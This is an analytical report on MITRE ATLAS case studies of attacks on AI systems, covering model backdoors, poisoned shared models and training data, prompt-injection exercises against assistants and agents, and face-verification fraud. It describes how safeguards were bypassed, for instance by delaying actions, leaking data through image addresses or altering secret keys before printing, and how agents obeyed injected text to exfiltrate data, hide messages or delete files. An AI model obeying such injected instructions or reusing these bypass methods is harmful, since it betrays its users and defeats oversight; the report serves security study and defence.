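A backdoor is hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger. In CS0013, Li, Hua and colleagues (*DeepPayload*, 2021) added backdoors to finished models in the compiled form found in phone apps, without needing the training data or retraining the models.

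The method adds a second, very small network that looks for the trigger. If the trigger is absent, the app receives the original model's answer. If it is present, the app receives an answer chosen by the attacker. An ordinary program would do this with an "if" statement, which neural networks lack, so the researchers built one out of arithmetic:

$$o(x) = m\,o^{*} + (1-m)\,f(x), \qquad m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

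Here $f(x)$ is the original model's answer to the image $x$, $o^{*}$ is the attacker's answer, and $g(x)$ is the small network's estimate of the probability that the image contains the trigger. Since $m$ is always 0 or 1, only one of the two answers remains.

To insert this into an app, the researchers converted the compiled model into a graph in which each node is a mathematical operation. The input node has no incoming connections, and the output node has no outgoing ones. They fed the input through a step that resizes the image and into the trigger detector, then connected both answers to a new output. They gave the new output the old one's name so that the app would find it, and recompiled the graph.

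The trigger had to work as a real object in front of a camera. The researchers made thousands of training images from five photographs of each trigger, pasting it into ordinary pictures at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. They also pasted in unrelated objects to teach the detector to ignore them. The detector uses the strongest response anywhere in the image, at several scales, so it can detect a small trigger in a corner.

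The researchers tested the detector on photographs taken by 30 people. It recognized a warning icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the pictures that contained one, a face mask in 73.2% and a handwritten letter T in 58.1%. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the detector's overall accuracy with the icon, which also counts pictures where it correctly found no trigger. In tests on five common image models, the backdoor added less than 2 milliseconds per image and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, which an app's owner would probably not notice.

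The researchers then searched 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 with a suitable kind of model. Their automated program replaced the model successfully in 54 of them, meaning that the app still ran without crashing. Twenty-one of the 54 had more than 100,000 downloads each, and one payment app had more than 100 million. The 62 failures had several causes:

- 34 apps had protections against repackaging, such as refusing to run without the developer's signature.
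- The program could not decode the model in 18 apps.
- Eight apps had models that did not take color images as input.
- Two apps used incompatible types of data.

Only the protections against repackaging were a real defense, since a more complete program could handle the other three problems.

The researchers demonstrated the effects on three apps. One read a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping", and another, for people with impaired sight, read a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. For a face authentication app, they set $o^{*}$ to the numbers the model produces for the owner's face, so anyone holding the trigger could pass as the owner. An attacker can calculate these numbers from a photograph.

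The 54 apps are those that would run with an altered model. The researchers changed their own copies of the apps, put none on anyone else's phone, and told the developers. An attacker would still have to persuade people to install an altered copy or reach the model another way. Antivirus scanners would probably not detect the altered apps, since none on VirusTotal flagged them.

Li and colleagues advised developers to encrypt their models and to have apps check for replacements. In CS0058, the security company Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android in 2025. Some were unencrypted, and Skyld captured the encrypted ones after the app had decrypted them for use. An app has to decrypt a model to run it, so encryption can delay a person who controls the phone but is unlikely to stop them. Skyld gained white-box access to the models, the same kind of access that Microsoft's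 team got by breaking into a network.

### Shared models: getting an altered copy to users

Developers often download a ready-made model instead of training their own, which gives an attacker a way to reach them. In 2023, researchers at the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded this version, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, under the original's name with one letter missing. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers disclosed the exercise.

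MITRE ATLAS concludes that such a change can be hard to detect, because the two models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark. But ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language. The small difference shows that the edit did not damage the model in general, but it is little evidence of whether a test of factual knowledge would catch the change. The exercise also shows that the researchers could publish an altered model, but ATLAS gives no number of downloads, so it is unclear whether anyone used it.

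In CS0027, a researcher known as threlfall_hax registered accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real companies. Employees of those companies took them for official accounts, asked to join and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and replace. He also hid Sliver, an open-source tool for controlling other people's computers, inside a model so that it would run when someone loaded the file. For the later steps, ATLAS mostly describes what he could have done, such as sending out stolen credentials. It does not give the number of companies or employees involved.

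Companies often package a program and any models it uses into a container image, which their servers fetch from a registry. In CS0028, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private registries exposed to the internet, about 70% of which let outsiders write as well as read. The researchers downloaded more than 20,000 images, which contained 1,453 different AI models, including some for recognizing faces and identity documents.

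These figures measure exposure. An attacker could have altered a model and put it back under the same name, and the company's servers might then have installed it automatically. ATLAS lists this among the procedure's steps, but only as something an adversary could do. The figures also do not show how many of the writable registries held models, or how many supplied systems in use.

Two newer exercises, added to ATLAS in July 2026, tested more of the route from a shared model to a running system:

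- **Reused names (CS0065):** Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, registered deleted account names on Hugging Face and published malicious models under the old addresses. Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms still offered models from those addresses, and the team managed to run its own code where the platforms deployed the replacements.
- **Altered templates (CS0064):** Pillar Security and Fujitsu left the weights of 18 models alone and changed the chat template, a small file that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. When a trigger appeared, the template added the attacker's instructions. Checking the weights would not reveal this.

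Shared code is also a risk. In CS0018, Tony Piazza showed that a notebook shared through Google Colab, a service for running code online, could expose a user's Google Drive, including any models stored there, if the user gave the notebook access. Real attackers have since uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, although the ones in ATLAS carried ordinary malware.

### Training data: buying expired domains

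An attacker can also target a model before it is trained, by changing the data its developers will use. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), recorded in CS0025, pointed out that the pictures may have changed since someone compiled the list. If a website's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. The researchers called this split-view poisoning.

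The researchers studied ten datasets and found that an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in each for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, 0.01% is roughly 40,000. With $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had expired by the day of its release.

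An image list is worth attacking only if people still download from it, so the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The researchers returned an error message instead of an image, so they did not poison any dataset.

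To test whether poisoning would work, the researchers trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures. They could not change the captions, so they chose pictures whose captions already suited the attack. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter treat a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time. A thousand pictures is 0.00025% of the dataset, one-fortieth of the 0.01% that MITRE ATLAS gives as sufficient.

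The obvious remedy is to publish a hash of each picture with the list, so that users can reject any picture that has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets did this after the researchers contacted them. However, websites often resize or replace pictures for innocent reasons, so the check also rejects harmless pictures. By April 2022, five months after the release of LAION-400M, about 175 million of its images had changed noticeably, and a strict check would discard them all.

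Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. They searched LAION-400M and an older dataset, CC-3M, for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found no malicious cases. The only match was a domain in CC-3M whose new owner returned an advertisement in place of every image.

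## Researchers' demonstrations against chatbots and AI agents

Prompt injection is the main method in 25 of the 38 exercises that ATLAS release 2026.07 dates to 2023 or later. Few of these exercises involve proxy models or altered training data.

### From injected text to harm

A language model receives its whole input as one stretch of text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page that the software has looked up all arrive together, and nothing reliably separates the parts the model should obey from the parts it should only read. Most of the attacks follow the same chain:

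1. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, for example in a web page, an email, a shared document or the description of a tool. In a direct injection, the attacker simply types it into the chat.
2. The model treats the text as an instruction.
3. A connected tool carries out the instruction, or the user's screen loads a link or image that takes data to the attacker.

The damage from an attack depends mostly on what the system can do. A chatbot without tools can give a wrong or offensive answer, but an agent that can send email or run programs can do anything with those tools that its user could.

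Many of the targets use retrieval-augmented generation. When the user asks a question, the software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. An attacker therefore has to write something that the search will find. In CS0026, the security company Zenity targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Zenity sent a user an email containing false bank details for a supplier, worded to match the question an employee would ask before making a payment.

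### MathGPT: running the model's code

In January 2023, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp attacked MathGPT (CS0016), a public web app that answered math questions using OpenAI's GPT-3. The model was poor at exact arithmetic but could write programs that did it correctly, so the app had GPT-3 turn each question into Python code, then ran the code and displayed it with the answer.

Stumpp suspected from the app's behavior that it ran whatever code GPT-3 wrote. According to MITRE ATLAS, Stumpp confirmed this by asking it to ignore its instructions and print a harmless phrase. Stumpp then asked for the host computer's environment variables, which are settings available to the programs it runs. These included the app's secret key for GPT-3. A third request produced an endless loop, and the app stopped responding until its host restarted.

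Stumpp could have used the key to run up costs for the app's owner, but ATLAS describes this only as a possibility. Stumpp did crash the app, which was live and open to other users. The teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the software used to build the app, responded by filtering certain prompts and replacing the key.

Such a filter is a weak defense because an attacker can word the same request differently. Running the generated code in an environment that contains no secrets, and stopping it after a few seconds, would be safer. In July 2026 ATLAS added a general recommendation to limit the execution time, memory and spending of AI systems. Such limits would have prevented the crash but not the theft of the key.

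Similar flaws later turned up in the frameworks that developers use to build on language models. In CS0052, academic researchers found 20 flaws across 11 frameworks. The flaws let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, and the researchers showed that attackers could exploit them through prompt injection in apps on the public internet. In CS0062, from May 2026, Microsoft's researchers found a flaw of this kind in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents. The framework's search tool ran part of the model's request as code. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

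### EchoLeak: stealing company data with an email

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that one email could be enough to extract confidential data through a company's Microsoft 365 Copilot. ATLAS records the attack, EchoLeak, as CS0059. Outsiders cannot query a company's Copilot, as they could MathGPT, but they can email its employees. Copilot can read the emails and files that the employee using it can read, and Zenity's exercise in August 2024 had shown that it indexed every email in an inbox, even unopened ones.

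Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how it got past three defenses:

| Defense | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for prompt injections | The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The web address stood on a separate line, in a link format that the filter did not recognize |
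| A list of websites from which Copilot's window could load content | The address used a Microsoft Teams service on the list, which then fetched the attacker's page |

The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive details and writing them into the address of an image. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, and the request sent the details to the attacker's server. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

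Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still worked only if the employee used Copilot and the search retrieved the email.

Aim reported the flaw in January. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. The details became public on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings are for an attack that requires no account and no help from the user.

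ATLAS records uses of prompt injection to extract data from deployed AI products before EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call the first known case. In 2023 the security blog Embrace the Red demonstrated that ChatGPT (CS0021) and Google's Bard (CS0029) would leak a user's conversation through the address of an image. Bard had a list of approved websites, but the researcher got around it by hosting the receiving script on a domain owned by Google. Fourteen months later, Aim found the same kind of gap in Microsoft's product.

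Closing one such route leaves others open, so Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from trusted content. One way is to put tags around text from external senders and instruct the model never to follow commands inside them. This works only if the model obeys the instruction. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep external messages out of Copilot in some settings. That is more reliable, but it prevents Copilot from answering questions about those messages.

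ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT, would have been harder for a company to notice. An email with hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's research agent to search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or the company's monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no public evidence of victims.

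### Gemini: instructions in a calendar invitation

In August 2025 researchers working with the security company SafeBreach published a series of attacks on Google's Gemini assistant (CS0063), many of which started with a calendar invitation. The attacker wrote instructions for Gemini in the event's title. When the victim asked about upcoming events, Gemini retrieved the title and added it to the conversation. The instructions were to wait for a common reply, such as "thanks", before acting.

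This delay was probably important. In February 2024, Embrace the Red found that Google prevented Gemini from using sensitive tools in the same turn in which it read untrusted content (CS0038). The researcher got around this by telling Gemini to wait for the user's next message before acting. The SafeBreach attack worked in much the same way 18 months later.

What the attacker could do depended on the services connected to Gemini. The web version had access to the victim's calendar and email, and the Android version could also control the phone and devices in the home. The researchers demonstrated several effects:

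- Gemini produced abusive messages or promoted something of the attacker's choosing.
- It deleted calendar events or created new ones.
- It controlled the victim's lights, windows and boiler.
- It opened a website that recorded the victim's internet address and thus approximate location.
- It started a Zoom call that streamed video from the victim's phone.
- It copied data from the victim's calendar or email into a web address and sent it to the attacker.

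*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that the instructions take effect only if Gemini retrieves the event, which is not guaranteed. In the video attack, the attacker also had no way to send new commands after the invitation.

The researchers' paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), aims to refute the belief that attacking a deployed AI system takes inside knowledge, expensive hardware and expertise in machine learning. It argues that an attacker only has to send an invitation or email with a simple prompt in the subject line. In the face identification test, by contrast, MITRE's team had to build a proxy model and print an optimized pattern.

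However, an attack that is easy to send may still take work to develop. Zenity found the wording for its Copilot attack by trial and error on a separate copy of the assistant, and Aim had to find a way past three defenses. Once someone has published a working prompt, others can reuse it with little skill until the vendor blocks it. The researchers shared their findings with Google.

### ClawdBot: a skill that real users ran

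The exercises against Copilot and Gemini showed only what an assistant would do. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly tested whether actual users would fall for an attack. His target was ClawdBot, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw within weeks.

Users can extend ClawdBot with "skills", packages of instructions for particular tasks, which they share on the site ClawdHub. O'Reilly published a skill that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported that he also wrote a script to add 4,000 false downloads to the skill's download count, because users relied on that number to judge whether a skill was safe.

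In the ATLAS procedure, which Prompt Risk DB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill* reproduces, the program that runs the skill is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attack went as follows:

1. The user asked the question that activated the skill.
2. Claude Code read all the files in the skill, including one with the injected instructions. ClawdHub did not display every file, so the user might not have seen this one.
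3. Claude Code asked for permission to run a command that would contact O'Reilly's server.
4. The server's name closely resembled ClawdHub's, and the user approved.
5. The command ran, and a message told the user about the attack.

Sixteen people downloaded and ran the skill in the first eight hours. O'Reilly's command did no damage, but a criminal could have used the same access to install malware. These sixteen cases show that some users would approve such a command, but not what share would, because ATLAS does not report how many people saw the skill or refused permission.

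The gap between 16 users and more than 4,000 recorded downloads is a reason for caution about CS0022, in which researchers found that ChatGPT and other models sometimes recommended software packages that did not exist. They published an empty package under one of the invented names and counted over 30,000 downloads. An attacker could have put malware in it. But the count does not show how many people followed a model's bad advice, because automated systems also download packages and people can find a package without a chatbot's help.

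O'Reilly had also found hundreds of ClawdBot control panels open to the internet (CS0048). Some had no login, and a configuration error let him bypass the login on others. From the panels he obtained keys and access codes for Anthropic, Telegram, Slack and Signal accounts, and in at least one case he gained full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran. He could give the agent commands directly, so he did not need to plant instructions in an email or web page.

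O'Reilly told 404 Media that all the flaws he found had affected ordinary software for decades. He said of agents, "Every useful capability is also an attack surface." He added that Steinberger had responded quickly and begun releasing fixes.

Malicious skills were already circulating about a week after the test, according to OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* (2026), and Snyk also described an active campaign on the site. Neither source connects these attacks to O'Reilly's test. ATLAS has four OpenClaw cases, all of them exercises. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls the cases MITRE analyzed "incidents" and draws conclusions about the techniques adversaries rely on. The exercises are evidence of which techniques worked for researchers, but real attackers may choose others.

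### The other demonstrations

The table covers most of the remaining prompt injections. A dash means that ATLAS reports no vendor response, although the vendor may have made one.

| Case and target | Entry point | Effect | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS0020, Bing Chat | Web page open in the browser | Chatbot coaxes personal details from the user and offers a link that leaks them | – |
| CS0021, ChatGPT | Web page | Conversation leaks through an image | – |
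| CS0029, Bard | Shared document | Conversation leaks through an image | Google fixed it |
| CS0026, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | User receives false bank details with a convincing citation | Microsoft said it was investigating |
| CS0035, Slack AI | Post in a public channel | User receives a link that leaks a key from a private channel | – |
| CS0038, Gemini | Email | Assistant retrieves a private document | – |
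| CS0040, ChatGPT | Shared document | False facts enter the assistant's long-term memory | – |
| CS0066, ChatGPT | Email | Data leaks from connected services, in later chats too | – |
| CS0060, Lenovo's support chatbot | Chat message | Attacker obtains a human support agent's login cookie | Lenovo reported corrective action |
| CS0039, Atlassian's tools for Jira | Support ticket | Details of other tickets appear in a reply | – |
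| CS0037, agent built in Copilot Studio | Email | Agent emails customer records to the attacker | Microsoft fixed it |
| CS0045, Cursor | Web page read by a tool | Coding assistant sends out files containing credentials | – |
| CS0054, agents with remote tools | Description of a tool | Agent sends out files containing credentials | – |
| CS0067, Claude Code on GitHub | Issue or comment | Agent reveals a secret key | Anthropic fixed it in six days |
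| CS0046, Claude's computer use | PDF file | Agent deletes the user's files | – |
| CS0055, Claude's computer use | Web page | Agent downloads and runs a program | – |
| CS0051, OpenClaw | Web page | Attacker gains lasting control of the agent | – |

Some of these attacks need a person to make a mistake. The Slack user has to click the link, and the Copilot user has to send the payment. In the Lenovo case, the chatbot produced web code that the site saved in the chat history. The researchers then asked for a human support agent. When the agent opened the history, the agent's browser ran the code and sent the login cookie to the researchers. Lenovo could have prevented this by treating the chatbot's output as untrusted, as websites normally treat text typed by a visitor.

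Other demonstrations got past narrow safeguards. By September 2025, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building new web addresses out of a user's data. In CS0066, the security company Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each character and telling ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the data. In CS0067, Microsoft's researchers told Claude Code to remove the standard opening characters from a secret key before printing it. This got past both Claude's refusal to reveal keys and GitHub's automatic search for them. Anthropic's fix blocked the agent from reading the system files that contained the key, so it does not depend on recognizing the key in the output.

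Asking the user for permission helps only if the user can judge the request. In CS0045, Cursor asked before running the command, but the testers had encoded it so that its purpose was hard to see. An attacker may also be able to disable such requests. CS0050 describes a conventional web attack, without prompt injection, in which a user of OpenClaw only had to click a malicious link. Code on the page then stole the token that gave access to the agent, turned off the confirmation prompts and ran commands on the computer outside the agent's container.

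In several cases the effects outlasted the conversation. Radware placed instructions in ChatGPT's memory to save sensitive information from later chats and to keep checking for new emails from the attacker. HiddenLayer, another security company, added instructions to the text that OpenClaw reads at the start of each session, which let the attacker send OpenClaw further commands (CS0051). In CS0024, three researchers built Morris II, a worm that spread by making an email assistant include the malicious prompt in its replies, so that other assistants would read it and do the same.

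In CS0061, the attacker already has malware on the victim's computer and uses a chatbot to communicate with it. Check Point, a security company, had the malware ask Grok or Microsoft Copilot to open a web address that the attacker controlled. The request carried stolen data out, and the chatbot's answer brought commands back. A company monitoring its network could mistake this traffic for an employee using a chatbot. The method worked without an account, so the AI company had no login or key to cancel.

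### Targets built for the test

In CS0037, Zenity showed that a customer service agent would hand over a company's complete customer records. The agent was not in ordinary use. Zenity had built it for itself in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modeling it on one made by the consulting firm McKinsey. The researchers sent emails to find out which files and tools the agent could use, then asked it to collect the records and email them out.

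The exercise is good evidence about Copilot Studio, since Microsoft acknowledged the problem and blocked the prompts. It is weaker evidence about the companies that use it, because the same attack would achieve much less against an agent that had access to fewer records or could email only the company's own staff. ATLAS warns that other prompts may still work, so these limits would be useful even after Microsoft's fix.

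The attack on Claude Code on GitHub also took place in a laboratory setup, although the software was the version available to customers. ATLAS describes the target of the Morris II worm only as an email assistant that uses retrieval, without naming a commercial product. The assistant read every incoming email and drafted replies automatically. How far such a worm could spread in practice would depend on how many people used assistants with similar settings and whether they sent the drafts without checking them.

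### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

Companies have rejected some findings without denying that the attack works. In CS0036 (AIKatz), Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the memory of the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. An attacker with a token could read the victim's chats and uploaded files, add prompts to a conversation and edit the history to hide the added prompts. The attacker would first need access to the victim's computer.

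Anthropic closed the report as informational because the attack was local. Microsoft decided that the attack did not cross a security boundary and so did not qualify for an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. OpenAI also closed the report as informational and said it was up to Microsoft to patch the behavior.

The companies' argument is reasonable, because someone who controls a person's computer can often read files and record keystrokes anyway, and no chat app can fully protect its user from that. But the token also gives access to conversations stored on the company's servers, and the attacker can plant false memories that would still affect new chats after the intruder is removed from the computer.

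The dispute in CS0041 was about who is responsible for what a user chooses to install. Pillar Security hid instructions in rules files, which tell coding assistants how to write code. Developers often copy these files from one another. The instructions were written in characters that are invisible in code editors and on GitHub's review pages. They made the assistant add a malicious script to the web pages it wrote, without telling the user. Pillar demonstrated the attack on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but ATLAS describes sharing the file with other developers only as something Pillar could have done.

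Cursor replied that users were responsible for this risk. Coding assistants are supposed to follow rules files, and developers should check what they copy, but developers cannot check text that the usual tools do not display. To address this, GitHub added a warning to its website that appears when a file contains hidden text. The warning does not reach people who get the file elsewhere, and it does not stop an assistant from following the hidden instructions.

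## Fraud against facial recognition and identity checks

Banks, benefit offices and company registries often check people's identities through their phones. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or short video, and software decides whether a real person is present and matches the document. Four ATLAS cases concern attacks on such checks. Two led to prosecutions, one for a false-invoice scheme in Shanghai (CS0004) and the other for benefit fraud in California (CS0017). CS0034 covers a deepfake tool on sale to criminals, and CS0033 is a test by iProov, which sells face verification.

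### How camera injection works

A remote check usually makes two judgments. The first is the liveness check, which can be active or passive. An active check asks the user to blink, nod or turn their head. A passive check asks for nothing and looks for signs of a photograph or screen, such as odd textures or reflections. The second judgment compares the face with a reference photo, for example the one on a driver's license. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. In simplified form, it accepts the applicant if

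$$L(v) > \tau_L \quad \text{and} \quad \operatorname{sim}\big(e(v),\, e(r)\big) > \tau_S$$

Here $v$ is the selfie or video, $r$ is the reference photo, $L$ is the liveness score, $e$ turns a face into numbers, and the two values of $\tau$ are thresholds. The result is meaningful only if $v$ has just come from a real camera and $r$ comes from a genuine document. In all four cases, the attack breaks at least one of these conditions.

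*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes one popular design, in which the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. The server therefore depends on what the phone sends. Normally, an app requests camera images from the phone's operating system. In a camera injection attack, other software on the phone responds to that request with a video the attacker chose, and the app sends it to the server as if it were live.

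When an attacker holds a photograph, mask or screen up to a camera, the camera records glare, edges and the pixel pattern of a screen, which a liveness check can look for. Injected video avoids these traces because it bypasses the camera, but it may still contain flaws left by the software that made it.

### The Shanghai invoice scheme

*“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏* (Lan, 2021), by a reporter at the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph, gives the most detailed account of the Shanghai case. It draws on information from prosecutors in the city's Hongkou District. The gang registered shell companies so that it could issue and sell false invoices for value-added tax.

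The face check was an important barrier because the registry had few others. In a 2021 reply to a city legislator, *对市十五届人大五次会议第0369号代表建议的答复*, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation explained that the law gave officials no basis for requiring shareholders to appear in person. Officials checked only that the documents were complete and in the right form. The city's online platform also compared names and identity numbers with the national population database, but a real person's stolen details would match.

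Lan's report and the MITRE ATLAS procedure together give the following steps:

1. The gang bought high-definition portraits and identity card details, at about 30 yuan (less than $5) per person.
2. They used an app to animate each portrait, producing clips in which the face nodded, shook, blinked and opened its mouth.
3. They prepared cheap phones with customized versions of Android and a virtual camera app.
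4. When the registration platform asked for a face check, the phone's camera did not start, and the platform received a clip instead.
5. They got past the face check in a widely used app for managing electronic business licenses, downloaded the license and added the details of a clerk.
6. The invoice sellers used the license in the clerk's name to issue invoices.

The clips worked because active liveness checks tend to ask for the same few movements, so the gang could prepare a clip of each one in advance from a single still photograph.

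ATLAS lists the tax office's facial recognition service as the target and describes the attackers registering accounts in the tax system. According to Lan, the face checks came earlier, in company registration and in the license app. The invoices were tax documents, which may explain the confusion.

ATLAS also attributes the attack to "two individuals", but Lan describes several defendants, including members who specialized in defeating face checks. Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reported from a briefing by the Hongkou prosecutors that these specialists had also helped other customers get past government, security, payment and consumer apps. They were criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information, a separate offense from issuing false invoices.

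The description of the method comes largely from a suspect's statement, but MITRE's record offers some corroboration. MITRE created the record in December 2020 from a report by Ant Group, several months before Lan's article appeared, and the two accounts agree on the main points. They may not be fully independent, however, because MITRE has since revised the record.

### What the $77 million measures

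ATLAS says the two men "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million", but the Chinese reporting does not support this. Lan puts the total value of the invoices, including tax, at more than 500 million yuan. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* also values the invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. The $77 million is almost certainly this invoice total at a slightly different exchange rate. The South China Morning Post article identifies two of the accused by their surnames, Wu and Zhou, and says they had operated since 2018.

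Someone who sells a false invoice does not keep its face value, the amount that a client supposedly paid for goods or services. Shine's *High-value tax fraud case sees 5 arrested* describes another Shanghai case, in which clients who wanted to reduce their tax bills transferred money to the suspects' companies. The suspects sent it back with the invoices, after deducting up to 3%. They allegedly made more than 10 million yuan this way, using over 40 companies.

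At the same rate, invoices worth 500 million yuan would have brought the Hongkou gang at most 15 million yuan, or about $2.3 million. This figure is only illustrative, since the gang may have charged a different fee and neither Lan nor Yuan gives its earnings. The government's loss would be the tax that clients avoided, not the face value of the invoices.

Other English-language coverage made the same mistake. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reported that Wu and Zhou "allegedly netted" 500 million yuan. The South China Morning Post had written more cautiously that the fraudsters made "millions of yuan". The scheme produced false invoices with a face value of about $76 million and earned its operators an unknown, probably much smaller, amount.

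### A trade in face videos

The invoice sellers could hire specialists to defeat face checks for them. According to Lan, the specialists charged between 25 and 300 yuan per job. Lan also found online chat groups, some with as many as 300 members, where people bought such services and exchanged advice. One seller offered a modified phone for 1,650 yuan and promised that every app on it would skip the face check once the buyer had loaded a video. The head of a security company told Lan that some employees paid hackers 30 yuan a month to clock in for them through their employers' attendance apps.

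Police found a similar business in Hefei, China, in April 2021. According to Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), the suspects were animating photographs of faces when officers arrived. They sold the videos for 2 to 10 yuan each to customers who used them to register phone cards. The suspects' computers held more than ten gigabytes of face data, sorted into folders with photographs of identity cards. Dealers had resold these sets several times without the knowledge of the people pictured.

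BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes another case, in Guangzhou, where a court convicted people who sold personal information and used AI to make videos for face checks. ATLAS includes only the Shanghai case, so it understates how widely criminals in China were using the method.

### The man in the wig: ID.me

The California case has the strongest evidence of the four, because it ended in a federal prison sentence. From October 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) used a private company, ID.me, to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. Applicants uploaded a driver's license and a selfie. ID.me's system read the license, checked whether it was authentic and compared its photo with the selfie.

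According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, Eric Jaklitsch collected names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web and filed at least 180 false claims between October 2020 and December 2021. EDD approved dozens of them, and Bank of America mailed debit cards to addresses he controlled. He then withdrew the money at ATMs. The claims sought more than $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million.

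The release says only that Jaklitsch gave ID.me false information. The detail about the wigs comes from an earlier criminal complaint, which the Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* (2022) described. Jaklitsch submitted forged licenses and photos of himself in a curly wig. An investigator stated that Jaklitsch presented himself the same way in at least 78 claims, whatever the victim's age or sex.

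ATLAS classifies this as evading an AI model, but the face comparison gave the right answer. The man in the selfie was the man on the license, and he was physically in front of the camera. In the formula above, Jaklitsch supplied a genuine $v$ and a false $r$. The system failed to detect that the license was fake, so a more accurate face matcher or a stricter liveness check would have made no difference.

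The wig was also not necessary for the match, since his own face would have matched a license with his own photo. He may have worn it to make himself harder to identify later, but according to Frank on Fraud, a blog that ATLAS cites, his habit of appearing in cheap wigs helped ID.me connect the claims. To detect one person applying under dozens of names, the company has to compare applicants with each other, not just each selfie with its license.

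The Sacramento Bee reported that the investigation began in December 2020, after ID.me had linked Jaklitsch to 78 claims. By the time of the indictment in January 2022, investigators believed that EDD had paid more than $900,000 on about 68 of them. The failure rate of ID.me's check can't be calculated from these figures, because people it rejected may never have reached the stage of filing a claim. The dates in the sentencing release suggest that the fraud continued for about a year after ID.me's first warning.

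The sentence of six years and nine months also covered a disaster loan fraud. In July and August 2020, Jaklitsch or others working with him applied for loans in the names of businesses without the businesses' authorization. They obtained more than $1.2 million, and Jaklitsch withdrew over $777,000 of it in cash. The application required only minimal documents and a declaration that the information was true, and the release mentions no face check.

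### ProKYC: a tool on sale

Financial companies must verify their customers under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. In October 2024 Cato CTRL, the research team of the security company Cato Networks, reported that a group was selling criminals a tool called ProKYC to get past these checks. Its main intended use was opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges.

A buyer uses ProKYC to forge an identity document from real and false personal details, then to generate a selfie video with the same face. When the exchange asks for live video, the tool replaces the camera feed with this video. Unlike the Shanghai gang, the buyer does not need a photograph of a real victim, because the face can be invented. This also removes one way of discovering the fraud, since no real person will find an unexpected account in their name and complain.

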